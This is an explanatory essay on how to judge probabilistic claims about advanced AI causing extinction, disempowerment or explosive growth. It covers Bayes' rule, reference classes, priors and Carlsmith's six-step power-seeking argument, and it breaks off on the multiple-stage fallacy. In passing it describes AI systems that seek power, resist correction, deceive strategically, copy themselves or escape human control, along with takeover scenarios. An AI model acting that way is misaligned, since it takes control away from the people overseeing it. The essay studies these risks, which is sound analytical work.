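# How confident to be in plausible but unproven claims about the outcomes of advanced AI

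## The claims, and the tools for weighing them

Some researchers think advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity. Others expect it to bring economic growth many times faster than any on record, and many people expect neither. Published estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from well under 1% to above 99%, and no experiment or past case shows who is right. Judging how confident to be in such claims involves probability, evidence and the reliability of forecasters, as well as AI itself.

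The disagreement reached a wide audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Axios printed both statements in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), along with Hubinger's admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which relays the BBC's report, he called the risk from existing models "low" and worried about later systems that improve themselves.

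A week later Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, answered that the figure is "a hunch with a percent sign". She pointed out that AI extinction has no baseline like the century of safety records behind the odds of dying in a plane crash, or the physics and long observation behind a forecast of rain. The software engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, had already made the similar complaint that these numbers come mostly from judgement, but journalists and the public hear an expert's estimate.

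*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes p(doom), the industry's shorthand for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, as a subjective probability with no standard method of calculation. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts his own figure at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

Hubinger's 10% is a *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 10% finds the claim about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Shendruk slightly overstates the contrast with weather forecasts, because a 30% chance of rain tomorrow also concerns a day that will happen only once. But the weather forecaster has a tested model and thousands of earlier forecasts that anyone can check, while Hubinger has neither.

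*AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) describes another source of confusion. Inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, but outsiders hear it as they would hear one-in-ten odds of disaster from Boeing's head of safety. These readings are compatible. A 10% credence that comes from ignorance is as alarming as any other 10% credence, though it should shift more easily when evidence arrives.

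### Pinning down the claim

A claim must specify an event, a cause and a date before we can give it a clear probability. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, and Hubinger about the next ten years, which run to September 2036. Shendruk quotes Hubinger correctly but then restates the forecast as "by 2030". That makes the claim much stronger, because a constant yearly risk that adds up to 10% over ten years adds up to only between 4% and 5% by the end of 2030.

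The event being estimated also varies. Scribner notes that "doom" can mean literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats extinction, collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints. People who lived comfortably under machines they could never overrule would be disempowered but not extinct. Lists of famous people's estimates tend to ignore these differences. For example, Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction and lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10% to 25%, but the 25% Amodei gave Axios was for things going "really, really badly".

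Surveys can build the distinctions into their questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked each participant about one of three possibilities: AI advances causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the same outcome within 100 years, or the same outcome through human inability to control advanced AI. A consistent person cannot give either of the narrower versions a higher probability than the broad one, but because different people answered each version, a narrower one could easily receive a higher probability.

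These are all *extreme-outcome claims*, meaning claims that advanced AI will cause something unprecedented in scale, whether human extinction, permanent disempowerment or explosive economic growth.

### Plausible but unproven

A claim is plausible but unproven if it has a stated mechanism and no known refutation, but no direct observation or accepted theory establishes it. Perpetual motion doesn't qualify because physics rules it out. The claim that a large enough asteroid would cause a mass extinction is too well established to qualify, since physics and the geological record both support it.

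A stated mechanism is a series of steps from the present to the outcome, each specific enough to dispute. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe several in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, written for people who hear the warning that AI could cause human extinction and ask "But how?". They sort the possibilities by who, if anyone, intends to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, a small group of individuals, or the AI itself. In the story where nobody intends to kill, businesses hand their correspondence and then their labour to machines, robots acquire legal rights and political weight, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most of the remaining humans starve. Critch and Tsimerman offer these stories as possibilities that people can work to avoid. A story can show how an outcome might happen but not how probable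 it is, and every extra detail that makes the story more vivid also makes that exact version less likely.

An argument can have known objections and still have no known refutation. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes the debate as layers: the arguments that first come to mind, the common replies, the replies to those, and so on. In January 2025 his main argument was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now places his arguments from that time in the bottom layer, where the arguments already have answers, but he is still too uncertain to recommend any position. An argument with no known refutation has survived the easy objections, but nobody has shown that it is sound.

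Some people deny that extinction claims are even plausible. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs three objections made by the investor Marc Andreessen: claims without testable hypotheses are closer to religion than to science, extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, and the story contradicts itself by imagining an AI able to destroy the world yet derailed by a bug or by blind rule-following. The objection about testability has force against a forecast with no date, because no amount of survival could refute it. It has less force against a dated claim such as extinction within ten years, which will be false if people are still here in October 2036. Even then, their survival would barely count against someone who, like Hubinger, had given the claim little more than 10%. The objection about contradiction assumes that a very capable system would have sensible aims, but such a system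 might be excellent at reaching a goal that its makers specified badly. The demand for extraordinary proof is the strongest of the three, and it amounts to saying that the claim should start from a low probability.

Researchers can also test some of the steps now. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 empirical studies on eight properties that an AI escaping human control might need or show, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of them independently rated whether each study measured what it set out to measure, covered the whole property, and would carry over to real use. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The evidence leaned towards strategic deception and against situational awareness (a system's knowledge of what it is and where it is running), while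 the two studies of self-replication gave opposing evidence. No study scored high on carrying over to real use.

Uuk and colleagues use "plausibility" to describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not to estimate probability. Thin evidence is compatible with either a high or a low credence. The evidence here is thin partly for reasons unrelated to whether the danger is real. The tests covered systems available up to mid-2025, and perhaps no responsible laboratory could run a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties.

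### Capability, catastrophe and growth

Claims about advanced AI come in three kinds, and people often shift from one to another when arguing. A *capability claim* is that AI will be able to do something by a given year, such as run a month-long software project without help by 2028. An *outcome claim* is about catastrophe or disempowerment. A *growth claim* is about extreme benefit, such as world output rising by 30% a year instead of the usual 3% or so.

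Capability claims are the easiest to check, and the people closest to the technology have predicted them well. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, grants that many insiders "have been right again and again" and have forecast capabilities better than he could, but he argues that this doesn't make their next forecast right. He thinks they underestimate the human bottlenecks in building models and overestimate how much AI will gain from working on itself. He considers the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, but takes seriously the chance of AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure. His position is consistent with accepting every capability result to date.

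*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets the claims out as branches of one tree. At the root is whether *transformative AI* arrives, meaning AI whose effect on society would be at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. If it does not, the tree has no existential risk from AI and no great acceleration of growth either. If it does, the next questions are whether AI takes over decision-making and, if so, whether its goals match human well-being. (The tree assigns no existential risk to futures without a takeover, so it leaves out the states, companies and individuals who do the killing in several of Critch and Tsimerman's stories.)

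The tree shows how much a capability result can change an estimate of catastrophe. If catastrophe requires transformative AI, the probability of catastrophe is the chance that such AI arrives multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. Someone who gives 50% to the first and 20% to the second gives 10% to catastrophe. If the AI then arrives, their estimate doubles to 20%. Someone who gives 95% to the first and 10.5% to the second also starts at about 10%, but the AI's arrival raises their estimate only to 10.5%, because they already expected it.

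The news raises the probability of catastrophe and of explosive growth by the same factor. If the first person also gave explosive growth a 30% chance once transformative AI existed, their credence in growth would double too, from 15% to 30%. Evidence favours one outcome over the other only if it bears on what happens once transformative AI exists, such as whether developers can control it or how quickly firms can put it to use. Test scores rarely provide that evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that benchmark performance does not reliably predict how a system behaves even in ordinary use.

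### Odds and Bayes' rule

The standard rule for changing a credence in the light of evidence is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The *prior* is the credence a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

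new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a person puts the probability of catastrophe at 5%, then learns that AI agents have evaded their developers' controls. If they judge this news twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, their odds double from 1:19 to 2:19, and their probability rises to 2/21, or about 9.5%.

The likelihood ratio compares how likely the incident is on the way to catastrophe with how likely it is in a safe world, and people easily forget the safe world. If those chances are 90% and 80%, the ratio is only 1.125, and 5% becomes 5.6%. A frightening event is weak evidence if everyone expected it in either case. Ratios from separate pieces of evidence multiply, but only if each piece adds new information, so two newspaper reports of the same incident count once.

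The rule also explains how people can agree about the evidence and still reach very different probabilities. Someone who starts at 0.1% and accepts the same likelihood ratio of 2 ends at 0.2%. To reach 10%, they would need a ratio of 111, or nearly seven independent pieces of evidence that each double the odds. They could disagree with Hubinger about the prior, the ratios or both, and we can't tell which from the figures alone.

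### Calibration and the single event

Bayes' rule keeps a person's credences consistent with one another but does not guarantee that they match the world. The usual test of that is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. About one in ten of the events to which a forecaster gives 10% should happen. Forecasting skill also requires telling likely events from unlikely ones. In a town where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella because it is the same every day.

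Testing a forecaster's calibration takes many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 10% chance, there is about a 35% chance that none of them will happen. It takes 29 such events for that chance to fall below 5%. A single event can come close to refuting a forecast only if the forecast was close to 0% or 100%.

Extinction by a given date is a single event, and forecasts of it are hard to score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each prediction to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting, a method that Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of everyone. If humanity is alive in late 2036, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.1% will have given that result 99.9%, and Hubinger, with his 10%, at most 90%. Survival would therefore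 favour the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.11. Extinction would favour Hubinger by a factor of at least 100, but nobody would be alive to record it. The same difficulty applies to the group medians from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, which were as high as 4.75% for extinction by AI before 2100. It also weakens Shendruk's remark that religious predictions of the end have been wrong every time, since anyone alive to check such predictions would find that they had all been wrong.

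One way around this is to forecast smaller disasters that people would survive. Tetlock is part of a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. Harford reports that they put the chance of the largest loss at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The forecasts of smaller losses will build up a record that people can score, and Harford thinks they might help us judge the larger risks. How much they help depends on whether large and small disasters have the same causes. A good record on billion-pound losses would show skill at predicting accidents that people survive and learn from, but in most extinction scenarios humanity gets no chance to correct the mistake.

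## Choosing a starting probability for something that has never happened

Marc Andreessen's demand for extraordinary proof echoes the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous in 1979. Sagan had in mind levitation, alien visitors and razor blades that supposedly stay sharp inside pyramids. But he never said what makes a claim extraordinary, as Deming (2016) points out in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, and people have since used the maxim against almost any idea that sounds strange to them.

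The idea is much older than Sagan. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would compare the chance that the witness was lying or mistaken with the chance that it really happened, and reject whichever was less likely.

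The entry on miracles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates this in terms of odds. If a claim starts out very improbable, and the evidence would almost certainly exist if the claim were true, then Bayes' rule reduces to:

new odds ≈ prior probability ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false

Suppose a witness would give a false report only once in a thousand times. If the witness reports something with a prior probability of one in a million, Bayes' rule gives a probability of only about one in a thousand that the report is true. Making that claim more likely than not would take evidence that arises falsely less than once in a million times. If the same witness reports something with a prior of one in ten, the probability that the report is true is more than 99%.

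In this form the maxim is arithmetic that believers and sceptics can both accept. It doesn't justify dismissing a claim permanently. *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* cites work by Rodney Holder and John Earman showing that enough testimony can in principle overcome any prior above zero. But according to an essay published by Internet Infidels, Bayes' rule shows how to update a probability and is much less clear about where the first one comes from. Applying the maxim to AI catastrophe therefore requires choosing a prior first, whether one in ten or one in a million.

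### Contrary to experience, or outside it

Hume also discusses a case that is closer to AI than any miracle. An Indian prince who had never seen frost refused to believe the first reports of it. Hume thinks the prince "reasoned justly", because frost, though it didn't contradict his experience, resembled nothing in it and so required very strong testimony. The prince was still wrong, which shows that someone can start from a sensible prior and reach a false conclusion.

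Hume's critics distinguished the unfamiliar from the impossible. Richard Price replied in the eighteenth century that a miracle is "different from experience" rather than contrary to it. More recently, the philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that anyone who distrusts every report without a close precedent must also distrust every spectacular scientific discovery. Deming goes further and calls a claim extraordinary only if a mass of observations directly contradicts it. For example, millions of falling stones are evidence against a hovering stone, but not against a flying machine, which has an engine and wings.

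Deming's standard for extraordinary claims is too generous. Deming counts past failures against a claim only if the new trial is identical in every respect, so earlier failures wouldn't count against a new design for a perpetual-motion machine. By the same standard, extinction by AI is not an extraordinary claim, because nobody has watched people live safely alongside more capable machines for a thousand years. Past cases should count to the extent that they resemble the new one in the ways that matter, but people disagree about which ways matter.

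### Reference classes

The usual method is to choose a *reference class*, a set of past cases, and use the frequency of the event in that set to estimate the probability of a new case. A car insurer, for example, looks at how often drivers of the same age in the same city have accidents. People have tried several reference classes for AI catastrophe, and the resulting probabilities differ enormously.

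One reference class is failed predictions of doom. A person who listed 200 of these and treated the AI prediction as the next one would have a starting probability of about half a percent (by the rule of succession, explained below). However, only survivors can compile such a list, and Shendruk's remark about religious predictions has the same weakness. Many of the old predictions also came from scripture, with no mechanism that anyone could examine.

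Another class is past technologies. Humanity has introduced thousands and survived them all, which suggests a starting probability well below one in a thousand. But the class is much smaller if we count only technologies that could plausibly kill hundreds of millions of people, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, and perhaps one or two others. With three such technologies and no extinctions, the rule that gave half a percent for the prophecies gives 20% for the fourth, because three cases are too few to support a low probability.

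A more worrying class is species that encountered a more capable one. Neanderthals and all the other human species disappeared after modern humans spread. Chimpanzees and gorillas survive, but in smaller habitats and with no control over their future. Most other mammals also survived our arrival. The implied probability of extinction therefore ranges from fairly low to nearly certain, depending on whether we compare ourselves with mammals in general or with Neanderthals. The class points much more consistently to disempowerment, since no other species can overrule us. The obvious difference is that people design and train AI systems, while none of these species had any say in what modern humans were like.

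In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that no reference class is suitable for estimating the probability of human extinction from AI. They accept that choosing a class always takes some intuition. For car accidents, they suggest, the choice might change the estimate by 20%, which is acceptable for an insurer. The choice is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no exact precedent, could still be classed as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is far more unusual than that. They consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, and say that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent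 AI or lose control of it.

Asteroids provide a contrast to advanced AI. No one has observed an impact big enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. Impact energy and frequency follow a regular relationship, which scientists can extend to sizes nobody has seen. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and destroy agriculture. Small and large asteroids obey the same laws, and asteroids don't change their behaviour in response to us.

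Data alone would not be enough to set a starting probability, as a calculation about terrorism shows. The blogger titotal took a study of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths followed a clear statistical curve, and extended the curve to the whole human population, which gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the calculation extends them by seven more. A very slight bend in the curve would make the estimate a thousand times smaller, and the slope had already changed considerably within the 50 years. A similar curve for deaths caused by AI would have far fewer data points and would describe today's systems instead of the ones people fear.

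Narayanan and Kapoor are right that we can't derive the chance of AI catastrophe from the frequency of past events, but past cases still provide some evidence. The history of ambitious research projects helps us estimate whether AI researchers will reach their goal, though it helps much less with whether they will keep control of the result. The lack of a good reference class is no reason to start near zero, because it removes evidence for a low number as well as for a high one. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to governments using these numbers, since governments have to justify costly policies to the public. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise.

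People often call the reference-class method "the outside view", meaning that the forecaster ignores the details of a case and looks at how similar cases turned out. But they now also use the phrase for extending a trend, deferring to a survey, correcting for a suspected bias, or just feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. The good record of reference classes comes mainly from cases where the new event closely resembled the earlier ones, such as the next in a long series of similar projects. If AI differs from the members of a class more than they differ from each other, the comparison is an analogy, which can be useful but lacks the record that would justify the same trust.

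### Indifference and ignorance

Someone who rejects every reference class might try to start from pure ignorance by applying the *principle of indifference*, which means giving each possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how the possibilities are divided. If they are catastrophe and no catastrophe, each gets 50%. If they are extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither, each gets a third, so the probability of catastrophe is 67%. Treating survival and Critch and Tsimerman's five kinds of omnicidal future as six equally likely possibilities would give extinction 83%.

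These answers differ only because the lists of possibilities differ, and if we are ignorant, we can't know which list is right. We could prefer a list whose entries seem about equally likely, but that requires a judgement about their probabilities, which the principle was supposed to supply.

A milder version of the same mistake is to assume that ignorance justifies a minimum probability. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks 99% confidence in anything would be arrogant, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. If Ed gave 5% to each of thirty independent disasters he knew nothing about, he would have to accept a 79% chance that at least one of them would happen.

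Ed can correct his estimate using Yellowstone's geological record, but AI has no comparable record. The example shows that "I don't know" can't justify a probability of either 5% or 0.007%.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace applied indifference to an unknown rate. Suppose that an event has the same chance of happening every year, but we have no idea what that chance is, so we treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each year without the event then makes the high values less credible. After *n* years without it, the chance that it happens within the next *m* years is:

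m / (n + m + 1)

The field of AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so it has gone about 70 years without producing a catastrophe or a machine that can do everything people can. The rule gives 10/81, or about 12%, for either event in the next ten years. If we instead start counting in 2012, when the current era of deep learning took off, we have only 14 years without either event, and the probability rises to 10/25, or 40%. For extinction from any cause, we could count the roughly 300,000 years that our species has existed, which gives about 1 in 30,000.

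The difference comes entirely from when we think the relevant conditions began. A person who starts in 2012 believes older AI systems were too weak for their harmlessness to count as evidence. A person who counts the whole history of the species believes AI has not made the present much more dangerous than the Stone Age. These beliefs are easier to argue about than a bare 40% or 0.003%.

The rule also has a flaw that no choice of starting date can fix. It gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, when *n* is zero. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, calculates that in 1956 the rule would have given a 91% chance of human-level AI within ten years. Changing the length of a trial from one year to two lowers this to 83%, and using months raises it to 99%. This is the problem with indifference again, since there is no natural reason to divide time into years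 rather than months.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson wrote this report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to estimate when researchers might develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort goes into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI yet. He asks what this person should believe about when AGI will arrive.

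His method keeps Laplace's formula but corrects its opening guess. Laplace's rule behaves as though we had already seen one success and one failure before the count began. Davidson keeps the one imaginary success and adds many more imaginary failures. With 299 of them, the chance of success in the first year is 1 in 300, and there is an even chance of success within the first 299 years. In general, if the first-year chance is 1/N, the chance of success within *m* more years after *n* failures is:

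m / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. After 64 years of failure up to 2020, Laplace's rule gives about a 20% chance of success in the 16 years to 2036. Setting N to 300 instead gives 16/379, or about 4%.

The choice of N matters more than anything else, and Davidson looks to four reference classes for it:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** Davidson lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the fact that successes are easier to remember, he gets a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. He considers this class the most informative.
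- **Technologies that scientific fields are trying to build now.** If the method gave each of them a high chance, it would predict an absurd number of revolutions per decade, so the first-year chance should be below 1/100.
- **Developments that transformed work and society.** Assuming that there have been two in history, and that they are more likely in years with more technological progress, the chance should be below 1/130.
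- **Famous mathematical conjectures.** About one in 170 of the unsolved ones was solved in each further year of research. The data are the best of the four, but Davidson considers this class the least relevant.

He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and calls all of these arguments fairly weak.

He then changes what counts as a trial. Progress might depend on the work that researchers do, or on the computing power used to train AI systems, more than on the passing of years. Both were growing quickly, so measuring by either packs many more trials into the years before 2036. These are his results for the chance of AGI by 2036:

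| What counts as a trial | First-year chance 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 | 1/100, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researchers' work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Computing power comparable to a human brain became affordable in roughly 2000. To combine the different versions, Davidson gives each one a starting weight, then lowers the weight of those that had made AGI by 2020 seem more likely. He also gives some weight, 10% in his central case, to the possibility that AGI is impossible. His central estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high choices give 1% and 18% by 2036. He set the weights by intuition and says that others using the same method would get different results.

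A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, called it useless because there was no clear "first trial" at building AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson replies to this kind of objection that the trials don't have to be real. The formula spreads belief over how much effort AGI will take, and its inputs matter more than the story about trials. He also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Those models gave much lower probabilities in the early decades, but later ones were within a factor of two of those from his formula. This answers the complaint about trials fairly well, but the choice of inputs is as subjective as before.

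The method has two limits that matter more here. It deliberately leaves out how capable AI has become, which many people would consider the most important evidence. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. That is much harder to argue about the systems of 2026, so the 8% can't serve as a current forecast. The method also estimates only the chance of developing AGI. None of Davidson's four classes helps estimate the chance that AGI would lead to catastrophe, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still fully applies there.

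### Explosive growth as a second case

Claims of extreme benefits also need a starting probability. If world output grew by 30% a year, ten times today's rate, it would double about every two years and eight months. No year on record has come close to that growth rate. The argument that such growth could happen is that AI workers can be copied, so extra output could pay for more of them, and they would produce still more output. Davidson has also written about this question, according to his profile at Forethought, the research organisation where he now works.

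Laplace's rule gives the same sort of answer for explosive growth as it did for catastrophe. If we count from 1950, the chance of at least one year of explosive growth in the next ten is 10/87, or 11%. If we count from 1820, when sustained industrial growth was beginning, the chance is 10/217, or just under 5%.

But economic growth has sped up before. For most of the time since farming began, output probably grew by less than 0.1% a year. The industrial revolution eventually raised that rate more than tenfold, so another tenfold rise would have a precedent, though the first took generations. One such jump in about 12,000 years suggests a less than 0.1% chance of another in any given decade.

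That calculation treats a decade of the Bronze Age as equal to a decade now. We could instead measure history by how often the economy doubled. Very roughly, it doubled eight times between the start of farming and 1800, and seven times since. One jump in 15 doublings, at today's rate of a little under half a doubling per decade, gives a chance of nearly 3% per decade, more than thirty times the calendar-based estimate. Davidson had the same problem when he considered counting attempts at AGI from 5000 BC. Treating every year equally gave about a 0.2% chance of AGI by 2036, whatever first-year chance he chose, so he recommended giving ancient years less weight, for example according to how much the economy grew in them.

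Extrapolating from trends produces no more agreement, because the result depends on the period chosen. Someone who extends the acceleration in growth over thousands of years will expect growth to accelerate again, while someone who extends the slowdown in world growth since the 1960s will expect explosive growth never to happen.

Comparing the two cases is a good test of consistency. A person who dismisses AI catastrophe because nothing like it has ever happened should be just as doubtful about 30% growth. Someone who says that AI will break every economic pattern cannot cite humanity's long record of survival as proof of safety. The cases differ because economies can speed up a little before they speed up a lot, while extinction has no partial version in the record. But preferring the good outcome should not affect the starting probability.

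### What a prior can do

These methods can rule out some starting probabilities, and they give no support for zero or 99%, but they can't produce a single correct one. If we take Davidson's range of 1% to 18% for AGI by 2036, and assume a 1% to 50% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives, the starting probability of catastrophe is between 0.01% and 9%. The top of that range is 900 times the bottom, and the 1% to 50% is itself a guess.

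Even so, stating a starting probability shows how strong the evidence and arguments must be to reach a given conclusion. Going from 0.01% to 10% requires a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,100, while going from 5% to 10% requires a little over 2. Someone who reaches 10% after hearing one suggestive argument probably started much closer to 5% than to 0.01%, even if they never stated a starting point.

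Choosing a prior can also reveal a belief that someone hadn't noticed they held. Davidson found that decades of failure to build AGI were weak grounds for giving a very low probability to AGI by 2036. To go below about 5% in his framework, someone would mainly need to have thought, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. Some people may believe that, and they can be asked for their reasons.

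## How far an argument can raise confidence

Past cases leave the starting probability of AI catastrophe very uncertain, so people who put it at 10% or more have usually got there through an argument. To turn an argument into a number, a forecaster splits it into steps, gives each step a probability and multiplies. If a catastrophe requires A, then B, then C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

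The bar in P(B | A) means "given that". P(B | A) is a *conditional probability*, the chance of B if A has happened, and it can differ greatly from the overall chance of B. Suppose a traveller's first flight has a 20% chance of running late, and a late flight brings a 60% chance of missing the connection. The chance of both is 20% × 60%, or 12%. If the traveller instead multiplied 20% by 13%, the share of all trips on which people miss that connection, they would wrongly get an answer under 3%.

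### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy like Davidson's report, applies this method to catastrophes caused by AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith argues that power may be useful to an AI system for almost any goal, because money, computing resources and freedom from interference help with most projects. A system with a goal its designers did not intend would have a reason to resist correction.

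The report is about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from having power. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). His steps all have a deadline of 2070, and each assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
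2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone: 40%.
6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had: 95%.

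These multiply to 5.1%, which he reports as about 5%. He is most doubtful about alignment (step 3) and disempowerment (step 5). Current training methods select systems for how they behave, without directly controlling their aims, and he expects this to cause problems. But training hard against visible power-seeking might remove much of it, and testing might catch many of the remaining problems. On disempowerment, a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of ending human control, and people might respond well to the early disasters.

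Small changes to the steps can change the total a lot if they all go in the same direction. Six steps at 90% give 53%, six at 80% give 26%, and six at 60% give less than 5%. Few people can reliably tell 80% confidence from 90% in a claim about the 2050s, but the difference doubles the total. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. His note on the change gives no new figures for the steps, but raising both of the 40% figures to 57% would be enough to bring the total above 10%. Someone who now considers the first two steps certain would get just under 10% from his other four figures.

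### What other people gave for the same steps

Twelve outside reviewers gave their own totals, ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Half were at 2% or below. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of AI catastrophe, gave the highest.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Carlsmith published their final medians, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

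| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible | 65% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% | 20% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 95% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% | 98% |
| Product of the steps | 5.1% | 0.2% | 69% | 0.00002% |
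| Total they stated | 5% | 1% | over 77% | 0.00002% |

(The superforecasters' medians don't multiply to their median total because the middle answer to each question can come from a different person.)

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much less worried about the rest. They differ most over disempowerment, where his figure is eight times theirs. They also differ widely over whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this largely a question of ethics, where a good forecasting record is less relevant. He moved his total only somewhat towards theirs, mainly because their written arguments didn't persuade him.

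Soares's and Thorstad's estimates differ by a factor of about three million, mostly because of the steps on alignment and disempowerment. Comparisons like this are the best reason to split an argument into steps, because they show people which steps to argue about even if nobody trusts the totals.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave the steps probabilities that multiply to 44% but put the overall probability at 65%. Like Soares, he worried that the method pushes estimates down.

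Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, raises this objection in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, using an example from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump won the nomination.

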